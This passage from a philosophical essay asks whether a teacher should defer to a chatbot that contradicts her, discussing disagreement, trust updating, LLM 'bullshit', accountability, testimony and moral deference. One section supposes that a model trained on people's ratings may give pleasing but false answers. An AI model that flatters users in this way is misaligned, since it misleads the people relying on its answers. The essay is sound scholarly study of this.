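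Elga reaches a similar position by defending the equal weight view, on which you give the opinion of someone you regard as your equal as much weight as your own, and extending it to people you regard as better or worse judges. On his view, when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you would have thought this, before thinking the question through, if the two of you disagreed. If you are right 70% of the time and a machine is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, your confidence should again be 21%.

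Elga does let you take into account the circumstances of the disagreement, including how sure each side was. If your share of a modest dinner comes to $28 and your friend says $280, you may favor your own answer, because you would have expected to be right in any dispute where her answer struck you as insane. So Ruth can count her certainty as evidence, but its weight depends on how often she has been right when she felt this sure and a source this good disagreed. She should weigh the machine's confidence in the same way, since a flat denial from a machine that usually hedges is stronger evidence than one from a machine that never hedges.

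The steadfast side has a good objection. Suppose the published studies favor repeating a year, Ruth has read them correctly, and the machine is wrong this time. Why should she give up a correct reading because of an incorrect one? The philosopher Thomas Kelly considers two equally capable people who disagree about the same evidence, which one of them has judged correctly. He finds it implausible that both should move equally far toward the other's view.

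Christensen answers with an imagined drug trial. Suppose there is a 50% chance that you have taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. You solve a problem and feel clear-headed. You should still doubt your answer, even if you got the placebo and your algebra is flawless. Your pill gives nobody else who looks at the problem a reason for doubt. Similarly, the machine's denial gives Ruth in particular a reason to doubt her reading of the evidence. If her reading was correct, she has been unlucky but not irrational. This seems right for her, because reading the studies correctly would feel the same as misreading them.

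The principle is still in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to it and proposes a revised version. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so by its own standard anyone who does believe it should become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, responds to this problem by retreating to views that recommend giving ground on many matters but not on disagreement itself. Christensen told the online magazine 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in conciliation than conciliation permits. These arguments don't help Ruth much, because her dispute is about schools, not about how to handle disagreement.

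### Opponents who disagree about everything

The equal weight view seems to have an absurd consequence. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about nearly every controversial question, so you might have to suspend judgment on all of them.

Elga thinks you don't, because people rarely regard their deepest opponents as equals on the disputed subject. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and the role of rights in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann set aside all these issues before judging Beth, Elga argues, she would lose so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth.

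Christensen is less sure, because Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to change your mind weakens gradually as the shared ground shrinks. You should move towards another person's view to the extent that you have good reason, independent of the dispute, to think she is as well informed as you and reasons as well. A stricter rule would make you move unless you had independent reason to think yourself better. That would be disastrous, because a conspiracy theorist could challenge so many of your beliefs that you had no independent reason left, and you would then have to take him seriously.

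Ruth could try to make her dispute like Ann's. She might reject the machine's whole way of answering because averages over thousands of pupils reveal nothing about a particular child. That objection would also undermine the machine's record, because she checked its answers against the same kind of research. But she accepted that record until it counted against her own view, so it is suspicious that she would change her standards now.

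It is uncomfortable when a principle requires the least of the people who disagree most widely. A committed conspiracy theorist could treat the machine exactly as Christensen treats the man in the foil hat. Still, a general-purpose chatbot usually has more common ground with him than a stranger in the street does. He can ask it about train times, tax forms or a broken boiler and see whether it gets them right. Correct answers don't prove that it is reliable on the subject of his theory, but they make it harder to maintain that the machine is simply deranged.

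### When the machine's reliability is in doubt

So far we have assumed that the machine is 90% reliable and that Ruth knows it, but many users have no record of a machine's reliability. Suppose you are 95% sure of a claim, and you think the machine is equally likely to be 90% reliable or no better than a coin toss. In 2,000 such cases, you would expect the machine to contradict you 640 times, divided as follows.

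| | Your belief is true | Your belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable machine contradicts you | 95 | 45 |
| A coin-toss machine contradicts you | 475 | 25 |

Your belief is true in 570 of the 640 cases, so your confidence should fall from 95% to about 89%. The machine is reliable in only 140 of them, so the probability that it is reliable should fall from 50% to about 22%.

It is not closed-minded to trust the machine less here, because given how sure you are, you would expect a reliable machine to contradict you only 14% of the time, while a coin toss would do so half the time. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of someone telling you that the Earth is flat. You should then find the claim slightly more likely than before and also trust that person less. Experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship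 between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) suggest that people reason roughly like this about human speakers.

The same step can entrench a mistake. Suppose the machine then contradicts two more of your beliefs, unrelated to the first and also held with 95% confidence. Your confidence that the machine is reliable falls to about 7% and then to 2%. The second contradiction lowers your confidence in the belief it concerns by only two points, and the third by less than one. Your confidence in the first belief, which had dropped to 89%, rises back to 94%. If the machine was reliable and you were wrong all three times, you have followed Bayes' rule throughout and still learned to ignore the source that could have corrected you.

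Elga imagines that you and a friend, who regard each other as equals, judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If you gave your own verdict extra weight whenever you disagreed, you would end up convinced that you were the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because you would have learned only that your friend often disagreed with you.

Christensen, though, describes a case in which similar reasoning is sound. Nearly all almanacs are 98% accurate, but one in a hundred is only 1% accurate. You have excellent reason to think yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac disagrees with yours once, you should become much less confident about that entry. If it disagrees on 17 entries in a row, you should conclude that the stranger has a bad almanac and go back to trusting yours, even on the first entry.

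The two cases differ because you had a reason to trust your almanac before the disagreements began, and the race-watcher had no such reason to trust himself over his friend. In the machine's case, the conclusion depends on whether your 95% confidence was justified. If only 70% of your firm convictions are true and you start from that figure, the first contradiction should lower your belief from 70% to 50%, and the chance that the machine is reliable from 50% to about 40%. After three contradictions, you should still give the machine a 24% chance of being reliable, instead of the 2% you would reach by starting from 95%. Overconfidence therefore leads you to hold on to the belief too firmly and also to distrust the machine more than you should.

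The problem can get worse if people allow that a source might be wrong more often than right, as they do in the philosopher Erik Olsson's model, which von Sydow and colleagues study. In the simulations, users start with a range of possible reliabilities for a source, averaging two-thirds. If the source then denies two separate beliefs that a user holds with 95% confidence, the user should lower that average to about 42%. A third denial would then raise the user's confidence in the belief it concerned from 95% to about 96%, because the user would now treat being contradicted as a sign of being right.

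Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 such agents over 50 rounds. The claim was always true, and in one set of runs the evidence supported it about two-thirds of the time. Among agents who talked to one another, those who revised their trust did better at first than those who kept it fixed. The fixed-trust agents later overtook them because some of the trust-revising networks had split into stable camps or settled on the wrong answer. Motivated reasoning could not have caused this, since the agents had no pride or loyalty to protect.

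Revising trust did not help isolated agents much either. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, gave each simulated agent ten pieces of evidence from a source of unknown quality. Agents who adjusted their trust to fit their beliefs ended up about as accurate as those who never adjusted it, and slightly less accurate when the source was good. They did somewhat better than the fixed-trust agents when given accurate information at the start about how often such claims were true. These models are simplified because the source just repeats a yes or a no, while a chatbot that gives arguments offers people more to judge it by. But they do show that a rule can be reasonable at each step and still lead people to badly mistaken beliefs.

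Agreement among independent sources can restore trust in a source that contradicts you. In their chapter "Testimony", Bovens and Hartmann (2003) analyze "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses who tell the same implausible story can earn more confidence than witnesses who tell a plausible one, because separate witnesses are unlikely to hit on the same strange story unless it happened. Madsen reports that their model also predicts that trust in a source can follow a U-shaped course. In the 95% example, the chance that the machine is reliable drops from 50% to 22% after it contradicts you. If a second independent source of the same kind contradicts you on the same claim, the chance that the first is reliable recovers to 27%. After five sources agree, it reaches 54%, above its starting point, and your belief has fallen to about 22%. Five chatbots trained on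 the same texts should move you much less because they aren't independent.

Ruth can also check the machine's answers against known outcomes, just as a pregnancy test can be checked against later births. Von Sydow and colleagues contrast this with judging a source by its fit with your current beliefs. If you had tried the machine on ten questions and it had answered nine correctly, the odds that it was reliable would have risen from even to about 40 to 1. After a contradiction, it would still have a 92% chance of being reliable, and your conviction would fall from 95% to about 70%, compared with 89% if you hadn't tested it. But this works only if you can establish the answers to the ten questions without relying on your own convictions. If Ruth marks the machine wrong whenever it disagrees with her, she is again judging it by its fit with her beliefs.

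## The case that a machine cannot be an authority at all

Preemptionists and total evidence theorists both assume that a machine can be an authority for Ruth if it is reliable enough. Some philosophers think it could not be one even if it were always right. They object that language models are indifferent to truth, that they understand nothing, that nobody can hold them to account, or that they cannot really tell anyone anything. An answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

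### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a statement "bullshit" if the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter just wants to make an impression. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they reasoned, then it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce text that sounds like a person's. On their account, even its correct answers are bullshit, since bullshitters are sometimes right.

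Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, turned the charge against Rico Hauswald, a philosopher who had proposed counting language models as epistemic authorities. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these steps:

1. An authority's word is a good indication of the truth.
2. A language model produces its answers without any concern for truth.
3. Answers produced without concern for truth are not a good indication of it.
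4. So a language model is not an authority.

Step 3 is the weak one. It holds for an example in Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*: a friend who has no idea how long he slept tells you "three hours" because it sounds low. You learn nothing about his night. But Ruth can test whether her machine is like this friend. Suppose she checked twenty of its yes-or-no answers and found eighteen correct. A source with no connection to the truth would do that well only about once in 5,000 tries. Hicks and his co-authors themselves allow that a bullshitter can beat chance. Hauswald replied to Mizrahi in the same journal, the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, under the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

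Indifference to truth still matters because it helps to predict where a source with a good record will go wrong. A source that doesn't aim at truth is right only when its actual aim leads to true answers. If a company trained its model to please people, the model should make mistakes where the pleasing answer is false, and a record compiled on uncontroversial questions would not reveal this.

The evidence that models are unreliable is out of date. Hicks, Humphries and Slater cited a lawyer whose ChatGPT-written brief relied on cases that did not exist, and a test in which ChatGPT supplied five references, all invented. Connecting it to mathematical software had helped only moderately. In December 2025, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* still argued that greater scale makes models more fluent without bringing them closer to the truth, and that search and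 other tools make them "more convincing rather than more knowing". As a claim about reliability, this is now wrong for some subjects. In mathematics, AI systems have produced research-level proofs that pass a proof checker. Proofs that only sounded right would hardly ever pass, because the checker rejects a proof with a single false step.

The claim about indifference also needs revising. Hicks and his co-authors suggested that a system's function, which comes from the process that shaped it, could stand in for an intention, and that ChatGPT's function was to imitate human speech. But developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding them for correct solutions or code that passes its tests. By the same reasoning, getting such answers right is part of these models' function. Questions like Ruth's have no such check, though. Where training depends on people's ratings,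 a model can be rewarded for an answer because it seems right, so the charge of indifference applies more strongly there. This supports a proposal that Wyatt takes up from Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) to judge a model's outputs instead of its attitude to truth. On that approach, the same model could produce bullshit about schools but not about algebra.

### Checking the reasons for yourself

Landes accepts that language models are bullshitters and argues that people can learn from them anyway. He imagines looking at Monet's *Haystacks* with a companion. Bored and wanting to sound clever, he remarks that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. The companion studies the painting, sees that this is true, and still knows it after Landes confesses that he made it up. If the companion had taken his word for it, the confession would have left no reason to believe the remark.

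Landes says the village was within the companion's "epistemic reach", meaning the companion could find out the truth about it with enough time and effort. Much of what a model writes is within its users' reach, since they can run its code and think through its moral arguments. If Ruth reads in the machine's answer that her forty pupils had no comparison group, she can see for herself that this is a problem, whatever the source. She can also look up the studies it cites, though that takes longer. But she cannot find out how those forty children would have fared had they moved up.

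This is a good defense of using language models, but it gives up the claim that they have authority. Landes concludes that we should treat AI as an untrustworthy helper whose work we need to verify, so he would let Ruth accept the point about comparison groups but not the verdict.

He may also underestimate how much the source of an argument matters before anyone has checked it. People can't check everything, so knowing who wrote something helps them decide what is worth checking. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that an article whose words a respected colleague chose deserves more attention than one that a model wrote and the colleague merely approved. That seems right, but the same reasoning gives some standing to a model with a good record, since its next answer is worth checking if nine in ten of its earlier ones were right.

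### Accuracy without understanding

Some scholars have argued that people ought to rely on a very accurate AI system because it has expertise and authority over them. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reply that accuracy isn't enough. They draw on virtue epistemology, which evaluates beliefs partly by the intellectual qualities of whoever holds them. On their view, an expert must understand the subject and display intellectual abilities. They argue that AI systems do neither, so they aren't experts.

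Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that no AI system is an authority. Jäger's grandmother was an authority on fish for her grandchild without being an expert, and Croce (2025), in *Experts, Epistemic Authorities, and the Problem of Public Exposure*, gives examples of experts who aren't authorities. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine also accept that AI can hold "weak authority in certain contexts", according to the summary of their paper in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice.

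They think a person who uses an AI system skillfully can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and a full authority. This account works well for a patient whose radiologist uses a program to read scans. It doesn't work for Ruth, who is alone with her machine. The hybrid would consist of her and a system that disagrees with her, so she would still have to decide whether to believe the system or herself.

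Whether a machine can be an authority also depends on what experts are for. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* defines experts as people who can advance their discipline, not just inform laypeople. A system that proves new theorems advances mathematics, whether or not it understands them. A system that summarizes education research for Ruth doesn't advance the field, but she only asked for a summary.

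Understanding might also matter to her because people who understand why something is true can usually tell when a change in circumstances would make it false. A system that has only picked up a pattern may fail without warning. Koskinen describes an example from 2018, when Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colorful patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. The patch made image classifiers label the scene a toaster almost regardless of the lighting, the camera angle or what else was in view, which nobody would have predicted from the classifiers' earlier scores.

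Duede argues more generally that neither the past success of deep learning models across science nor one model's past success on new data can justify believing that a model is reliable. If he is right, this is a problem for Ruth, who relies mostly on a track record. He notes that scientists often use these models the way they use instruments, but they don't judge an instrument's reliability from past performance alone. People trust a mercury thermometer partly because they know that mercury expands when heated. Nobody can give a comparable explanation of why a language model is right about schools.

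### Instrument or expert

The philosopher Boisseau argued in 2026 against comparing AI to human experts at all. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer that the comparison was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

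That description fits Ruth's machine, and it weakens Duede's objection. She can treat the machine as an instrument by asking it the same question twenty times, varying an irrelevant detail such as the pupil's name, to see whether the answer changes. She can also treat it as an expert by asking which findings its answer depends on, then looking some of them up. Neither test explains how the model works, but a machine that passes both has more in its favor than a good score on past questions. Ruth could not easily run the first test on a human adviser.

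Ruth might still want to know whether her belief is justified in a stronger sense. Hila (2025) separates externalist justification, which comes from a reliable way of passing knowledge on, from internalist justification, which Hila treats as a more robust standard of rationality. A reliable machine can give Ruth externalist justification. Internalist justification requires her to be able to see why the answer is right, and a machine can help with that only by giving reasons she can follow.

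### Nobody to hold to account

In large research projects, nobody can check all the work they depend on. A biologist who can't follow a colleague's statistics has to trust him to be careful and honest. This is what Baier called trust, as distinct from reliance, because the colleague could betray it. Many philosophers of science think that scientists may depend on work they can't check only if someone they can trust takes responsibility for it.

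Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI has broken this arrangement. On the accepted view, when we cross a bridge we trust the engineers and builders, not the bridge. Ordinary scientific instruments fit this view because somebody understands them, so a scientist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it. But many AI systems perform computations too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including their developers, and no amount of study would change that. Since no one can take full, informed responsibility for the results, and the system cannot take responsibility itself, scientists who depend on it have nobody to trust.

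Treating a person and an instrument as one hybrid agent doesn't solve her problem. Some philosophers allow this if the person can monitor how the instrument is working, which users of these systems cannot do. The philosopher Andy Clark drops that requirement, but then the person can't take informed responsibility for the hybrid agent.

Koskinen thinks philosophers have no account that fits both the way scientists use AI and the role of trust in science, but she does not call for a ban on its use. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an account for computer simulations. They argued that scientists may rely on a process nobody can follow if they have tested it thoroughly, its results hold up when they vary the assumptions, it has a history of success, and people with expert knowledge support its use. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but objects that it covers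 only reliance, not trust.

Ruth can rely on the machine but can't hold it accountable, and how much she loses depends on what accountability provides. It is partly evidence of reliability, because people who may have to answer for their mistakes have a motive to avoid them. That is useful to know about a stranger, but less useful once you have tested the source directly. Accountability also covers choices that a record of right and wrong answers doesn't reveal, such as researchers' decisions about which errors are worse and how much evidence is enough. The machine's flat statement that repeating a year does no good depended on some standard of sufficient evidence, and Ruth has nobody to ask whether that standard was sensible.

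Companies could take on more of this responsibility than they do. Koskinen's argument requires someone who fully understands how the system works, which seems too strict. Doctors used general anesthetics for well over a century without knowing in detail how they worked, and they were still responsible for the dose. A company could publish a model's error rates on questions about education and accept liability if those rates were false, even if it couldn't explain any individual answer.

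Mizrahi's second argument against Hauswald is that language models are not authorities worthy of our respect if they can't take responsibility for their outputs. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. This is hard to accept as a general rule about evidence. If a weather station that everyone had forgotten kept transmitting accurate temperatures, a hiker who had compared them with her own thermometer for a month would have good reason to believe the next reading.

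They have a stronger case about what happens when the machine's advice is wrong. If Ruth follows mistaken advice and complains to the machine, it will probably produce an apology. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that this would be bullshit too. An apology expresses remorse and accepts responsibility, and they see reason to doubt that a chatbot can do either.

### Whether a machine can tell you anything

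Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something. If machines have no intentions, their answers are not testimony on these accounts. Someone who defines an authority as a person whose testimony deserves belief will then conclude that no machine is an authority.

This argument seems to settle the question by definition. The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller imagine an announcement over an airport loudspeaker. They ask why it should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn about their flight in the same way in both cases. One could call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" and still treat it the same way.

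Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, tries to show that something more than the word is missing. His argument has six steps:

1. Cooperative speakers have "discursive respect" for their listeners.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, you must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions typically do.
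5. Only those who can speak cooperatively are able to do that.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

You have discursive respect for someone if you tend to take proper account of what they want from the conversation when deciding what to say, and act on it. If Ruth wants to know whether repeating a year works, a speaker who respects her will try to get the answer right for her. Almotahari defends the second step by appealing to reciprocity. We owe people who cooperate with us the same consideration, and anyone who takes it without giving any back is "mooching". So if a model respected Ruth, she would owe it respect. He thinks she owes it none, so it cannot have respected her.

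Someone who thinks that models adapt their answers to what users want to find out could still accept that Ruth owes her model nothing. Almotahari would reply that the model then has something less than respect. That may be right, but it isn't clear that what is missing affects what Ruth should believe. Suppose a local advice service sends her written answers, some by a retired researcher and some by a model. She can't tell which are which, and both have been right nine times in ten. On Almotahari's view, she has been told something only in the researcher's answers. Yet she has no reason to be more confident in one answer than in another, and finding out who wrote an answer would not change the odds that it is right.

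Almotahari suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks, which are indicators rather than informants. An informant tells you the time, while an indicator is something you can tell the time from. On this view, Ruth could still gain knowledge from her machine, though not by taking its word.

### Revising the concept or working around it

Hauswald thinks the problem lies in the usual definition of authority. If an authority must know or understand more than you do, and knowing requires beliefs, then a model without beliefs can't be an authority. But people's relationships with language models resemble their relationships with human authorities in several ways. Philosophers can therefore deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition, as Hauswald does. On his account, you defer to a model when you treat its outputs as indicators of the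 truth that are strong enough for you to believe what they suggest. Outputs that are reliably related to the truth can be such indicators even if the model has no beliefs, understanding or goodwill.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would be an authority on it. Hauswald could exclude them by adding Jäger's requirement that an authority be prepared to help, since nobody built the tree to answer questions. A thermometer would still qualify. Unlike a thermometer, Ruth's machine can assess evidence that she also has, and preemptionists rely on this ability when they say its verdict should replace her own reading of the studies. That ability would be a sensible way to distinguish an authority from a gauge.

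Bell doubts that a new definition would help anyone decide what to believe. If two AI systems give someone opposite answers, calling both authorities won't help that person choose between them. He also thinks new concepts can mislead. Freiman defines "AI-testimony" as output that no human had a direct part in producing. Bell imagines a student who has several models write an essay on the fall of the Soviet Union, picks one version and hands it in. The professor realizes that a model wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media. Because the student chose the version, it might not count as AI-testimony, even though the concept was meant for cases like this.

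Bell would keep the old concepts and use a human speaker as a model of the machine, roughly as a scientist uses one system to learn about another. The comparison is a good guide if the two share observable features that determine the answer in the human case, and if no known difference between them changes that answer. For example, people choose between two human experts by looking at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks people can choose between two AI systems in the same way, because none of the differences between humans and machines affects the answer.

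Bell is right about track records, but agreement among chatbots trained on the same texts is weaker evidence than agreement among most human experts, because the chatbots are less independent of one another. His method can account for this, since Ruth is supposed to look for differences that matter, but it requires more care than he suggests.

### What the denial would change

Suppose Ruth feels a child's forehead and decides that he has no fever, and then a thermometer reads 39°C. She will believe the thermometer, although it has no beliefs, owes her nothing and isn't an authority. Similarly, she cannot dismiss the machine's answer about repeating a year just because philosophers have shown that it isn't an authority. If it is right nine times in ten and errs independently of her, she should still divide her odds of being right by nine when it contradicts her. We can also rely on human experts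 without believing them on their authority, as *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out.

The case for preemption also mostly holds, because it depends on how Ruth's errors are related to the machine's, not on whether the machine believes anything.

The denial matters much more to people who have no record to go on. If a chatbot's answers are testimony, non-reductionists would let a first-time user believe them by default. If they are more like readings from an unfamiliar gauge, she needs evidence that the gauge works before she believes any of them. Few people check a machine's answers as carefully as Ruth did, so most users would lose their default right to believe what they read. (Reductionists never granted them one.)

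It also affects what Ruth can say to other people. When a teacher repeats a colleague's opinion to a pupil's parents, she can name the colleague, and the parents can ask the colleague to defend it. If the machine cannot vouch for its answer, and the company that made it won't, the parents have only Ruth's word that the answer is worth believing.

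## Whether moral questions are different

Suppose the machine also contradicts Ruth's moral conviction that a school wrongs a child by making her repeat a year against her parents' wishes. Few people would object if Ruth changed her mind about how repeating a year affects children because a reliable source contradicted her. But many would feel that something had gone wrong if she changed her mind about right and wrong for the same reason, and could defend her new view only by saying that it came from the machine.

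Moral deference means adopting a moral belief because someone else holds it, without seeing for yourself why it is true. Covaci (2019) observes that deferring to your professor about physics seems fine, while deferring to a reliable moral expert about capital punishment does not. In an example from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. *A plea for moral deference* notes that philosophers have called such deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

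In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about streets. He is happy to depend on Google Maps but not on the moral app. He thinks moral deference is worse than other kinds of deference when all else is equal, but accepts that young children must defer, that sociopaths often should, and that ordinary adults may have to when the alternative is doing wrong.

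Howell also separates kinds of moral deference that a chatbot's answer can easily mix together. If Ruth accepts from a chatbot that children do badly when schools overrule their parents, and then draws a moral conclusion herself, she has deferred only about a fact. If she cares about both the parents' wishes and the child's progress, and asks which should prevail, she is using the chatbot as a calculator for values she already has. If she accepts from it that parents' wishes matter at all, she has deferred to it about a value she did not hold before. Howell finds the first kind unproblematic, the second somewhat troubling and the third the most troubling. Much of what people call moral advice is of the first kind, and the earlier arguments about track records apply to it unchanged.

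### What the person who defers is missing

Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. For Hills, understanding why something is wrong means having certain abilities, such as giving and following moral explanations and drawing conclusions about new cases. Eleanor's friend can tell her that eating meat is wrong but can't give her these abilities. If Eleanor doesn't know whether the trouble with meat is the suffering, the killing or the damage to the climate, she can't work out whether she may eat oysters. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills as saying that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass".

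This doesn't mean Eleanor should have ignored her friend. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that testimony gives people knowledge at most, but denies that they would understand more if they ignored it. Eleanor had neither the answer nor the reasons before the conversation. She now has the answer and can look for the reasons, as a student works backward from the solution at the end of a textbook.

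Howell's own explanation concerns character. He describes Gary, who doesn't trust his moral intuitions and so consults Google Morals on every moral question and follows its answers. Gary has one real virtue, because he wants to get things right and has found a good way to do it. But his generous acts don't come from generosity or his honest ones from honesty. In a virtuous person, beliefs, feelings and motives support one another, but a belief that someone gets by deferring usually comes without the matching feelings and motives. You can believe a knowledgeable friend who tells you that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still feel nothing when you hear it. Someone who had learned only from others that suffering is wrong might likewise fail to care about it.

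This is convincing about the basics of morality, but hardly anyone needs to ask a chatbot about those. It is less convincing about Ruth, who already has the relevant feelings. She cares about both children and their parents but doesn't know how to weigh them against each other. Howell argues more convincingly that a verdict she didn't reach herself is hard to fit with the rest of what she thinks. If she accepts that the school may overrule parents about whether a child repeats a year, she still won't know whether it may overrule them about moving a child to a special class.

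A different explanation, associated with Sarah McGrath, is that nobody can identify a moral expert without already relying on a moral view. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she presents the oddness of moral expertise as a problem for people who believe in moral facts. You can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but a moral adviser only against your own moral opinions. If those opinions are good enough to test the adviser, you seem not to need one.

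Howell replies that you could test an adviser on questions you are good at and then defer on others, or accept other people's word that the adviser is reliable, as most of us do with physicists. Testing works only if success on the easy questions predicts success on the hard ones. Suppose one machine judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, as a utilitarian does, and another gives great weight to rights. Both will say that torturing people for fun is wrong, so Ruth can't use a perfect score on questions like that to decide which machine to believe when they disagree about parents.

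Doubts about reliability can't be the whole explanation. Howell imagines losing his memory and discovering that he used to believe abortion was wrong. Readopting the belief on that basis would seem odd, even though he has no special reason to think his former self was incompetent or lying, and would happily take his former self's word for his wife's name. Other philosophers think moral deference seems odd for a reason that also makes some non-moral deference look bad. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, for instance, compares it to deferring to someone no better placed to judge than you are, which suggests that the oddness should fade if a machine really were better placed. Lewis (2020) argues that no such explanation, or combination of them, covers all the troubling cases.

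### The risk of wronging someone

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, argues that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes a duty. His reason is that, other things being equal, people must minimize their risk of doing wrong, and relying on their own judgment is riskier when an expert is more likely to know what is right. Suppose Ruth faces a hundred decisions, each of which could wrong a different child. She would get seventy right on her own and ninety by following an adviser. If she insists on her own judgment, she wrongs twenty more children, who could fairly ask why her moral development justified wronging them.

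Enoch agrees that moral deference is fishy and explains this by the emotions that go with moral judgment. We want people to respond to the things that make an act wrong, such as a child's distress, which philosophers call caring about right and wrong *de re*. Someone who defers may care only about avoiding wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be, which is caring *de dicto*. Enoch considers this a defect, but he thinks the duty to defer remains.

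Howell could accept nearly all of this, since he allows that the risk of acting wrongly may almost always outweigh the value of working things out alone. But Enoch's argument applies only if the adviser is known to be right more often, and the problem McGrath raises is that Ruth has no obvious way to find such an adviser. The argument also concerns conduct more than belief. Howell distinguishes acting as though someone's judgment is correct from believing it, as when he wears the shirt his wife recommends without having an opinion about shirts. Ruth could leave the decision to the parents because she might otherwise wrong them, while remaining undecided about whether she would.

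### Verdicts or reasons

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system designed to help people make ethical decisions. An early one, MedEthEx, learned from a medical ethicist who rated possible responses to clinical cases against four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the system could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so it could only approximate its own trainer's advice.

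*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) compares later proposals for AI moral advisors. Supporters of "exhaustive" advisors hope machines will make better moral decisions than any person could, because machines are impartial, tireless and able to process more information. "Auxiliary" advisors start from values the user chooses, warn her about biases and recommend what those values require. The case for either kind rests on human failings. For example, people give to a charity in their own country because its cause moves them, even though their money would do more good elsewhere, or they know what they should do but spend the money on themselves.

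Landes and colleagues instead want advisors to be "inspiration machines", not "authority machines". An authority machine tells you to order the vegan pizza and not the steak, while an inspiration machine asks why you might choose the pizza. Like the companion in front of the Monet, a user who sees the answer for herself doesn't have to trust the source, so Landes and colleagues prefer "Socratic" advisors, which question users about their views. The difficulty is that a user will stop thinking if she treats the machine as an oracle, but will stop listening if she believes it is guessing.

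This seems right as advice to designers because it avoids McGrath's problem. Ruth can consider a machine's question about what parents are owed without knowing whether the machine is a moral expert. But the proposal doesn't cover what she should do if she has considered everything and is still unpersuaded. If she had good grounds to think the machine was right more often than she was, Enoch's example of the twenty children would still count in favor of following it.

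Landes and colleagues also worry about deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman fear that AI will erode what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. This is the capacity to see what a particular situation calls for, and people acquire it only by practice. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, which draws on Adam Smith, raises a similar concern. Its author gladly asks AI why the ocean is salty when his four-year-old wants to know. But when a child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the author thinks he should fumble through the answer himself, because both of them learn from the attempt.

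In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) replies that artificial advisors could help people develop practical wisdom. Yang argues that a machine lacks the moral perception that responsibility requires, so people can't hand their responsibility over to it and have a decisive incentive to keep the final say. The machine can then take over tiring routine work, and people can learn from each disagreement with it. This fairly describes how Ruth might use an advisor, but it is optimistic as a prediction, because people can stay responsible for a task and still lose the skill. Drivers are responsible for where they drive, yet Landes and colleagues cite research linking constant use of GPS to a poorer sense of direction. They cite no research showing the same effect on moral judgment, so the worry rests on an analogy for now.

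### Whether there is anything for a machine to know

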